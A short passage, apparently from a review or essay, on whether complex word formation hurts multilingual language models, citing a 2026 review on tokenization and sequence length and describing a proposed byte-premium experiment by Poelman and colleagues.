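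For now, the most plausible view seems to be a middle position, that complex words cause trouble mainly because of how current systems split and sample them. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that the gap between languages with simple and complex word formation becomes much smaller after researchers adjust for sequence length and vocabulary. To isolate the effect of the byte premium, Poelman and colleagues propose training two models for each language that are identical except that one gets a fixed number of bytes and the other gets that number multiplied by the premium.
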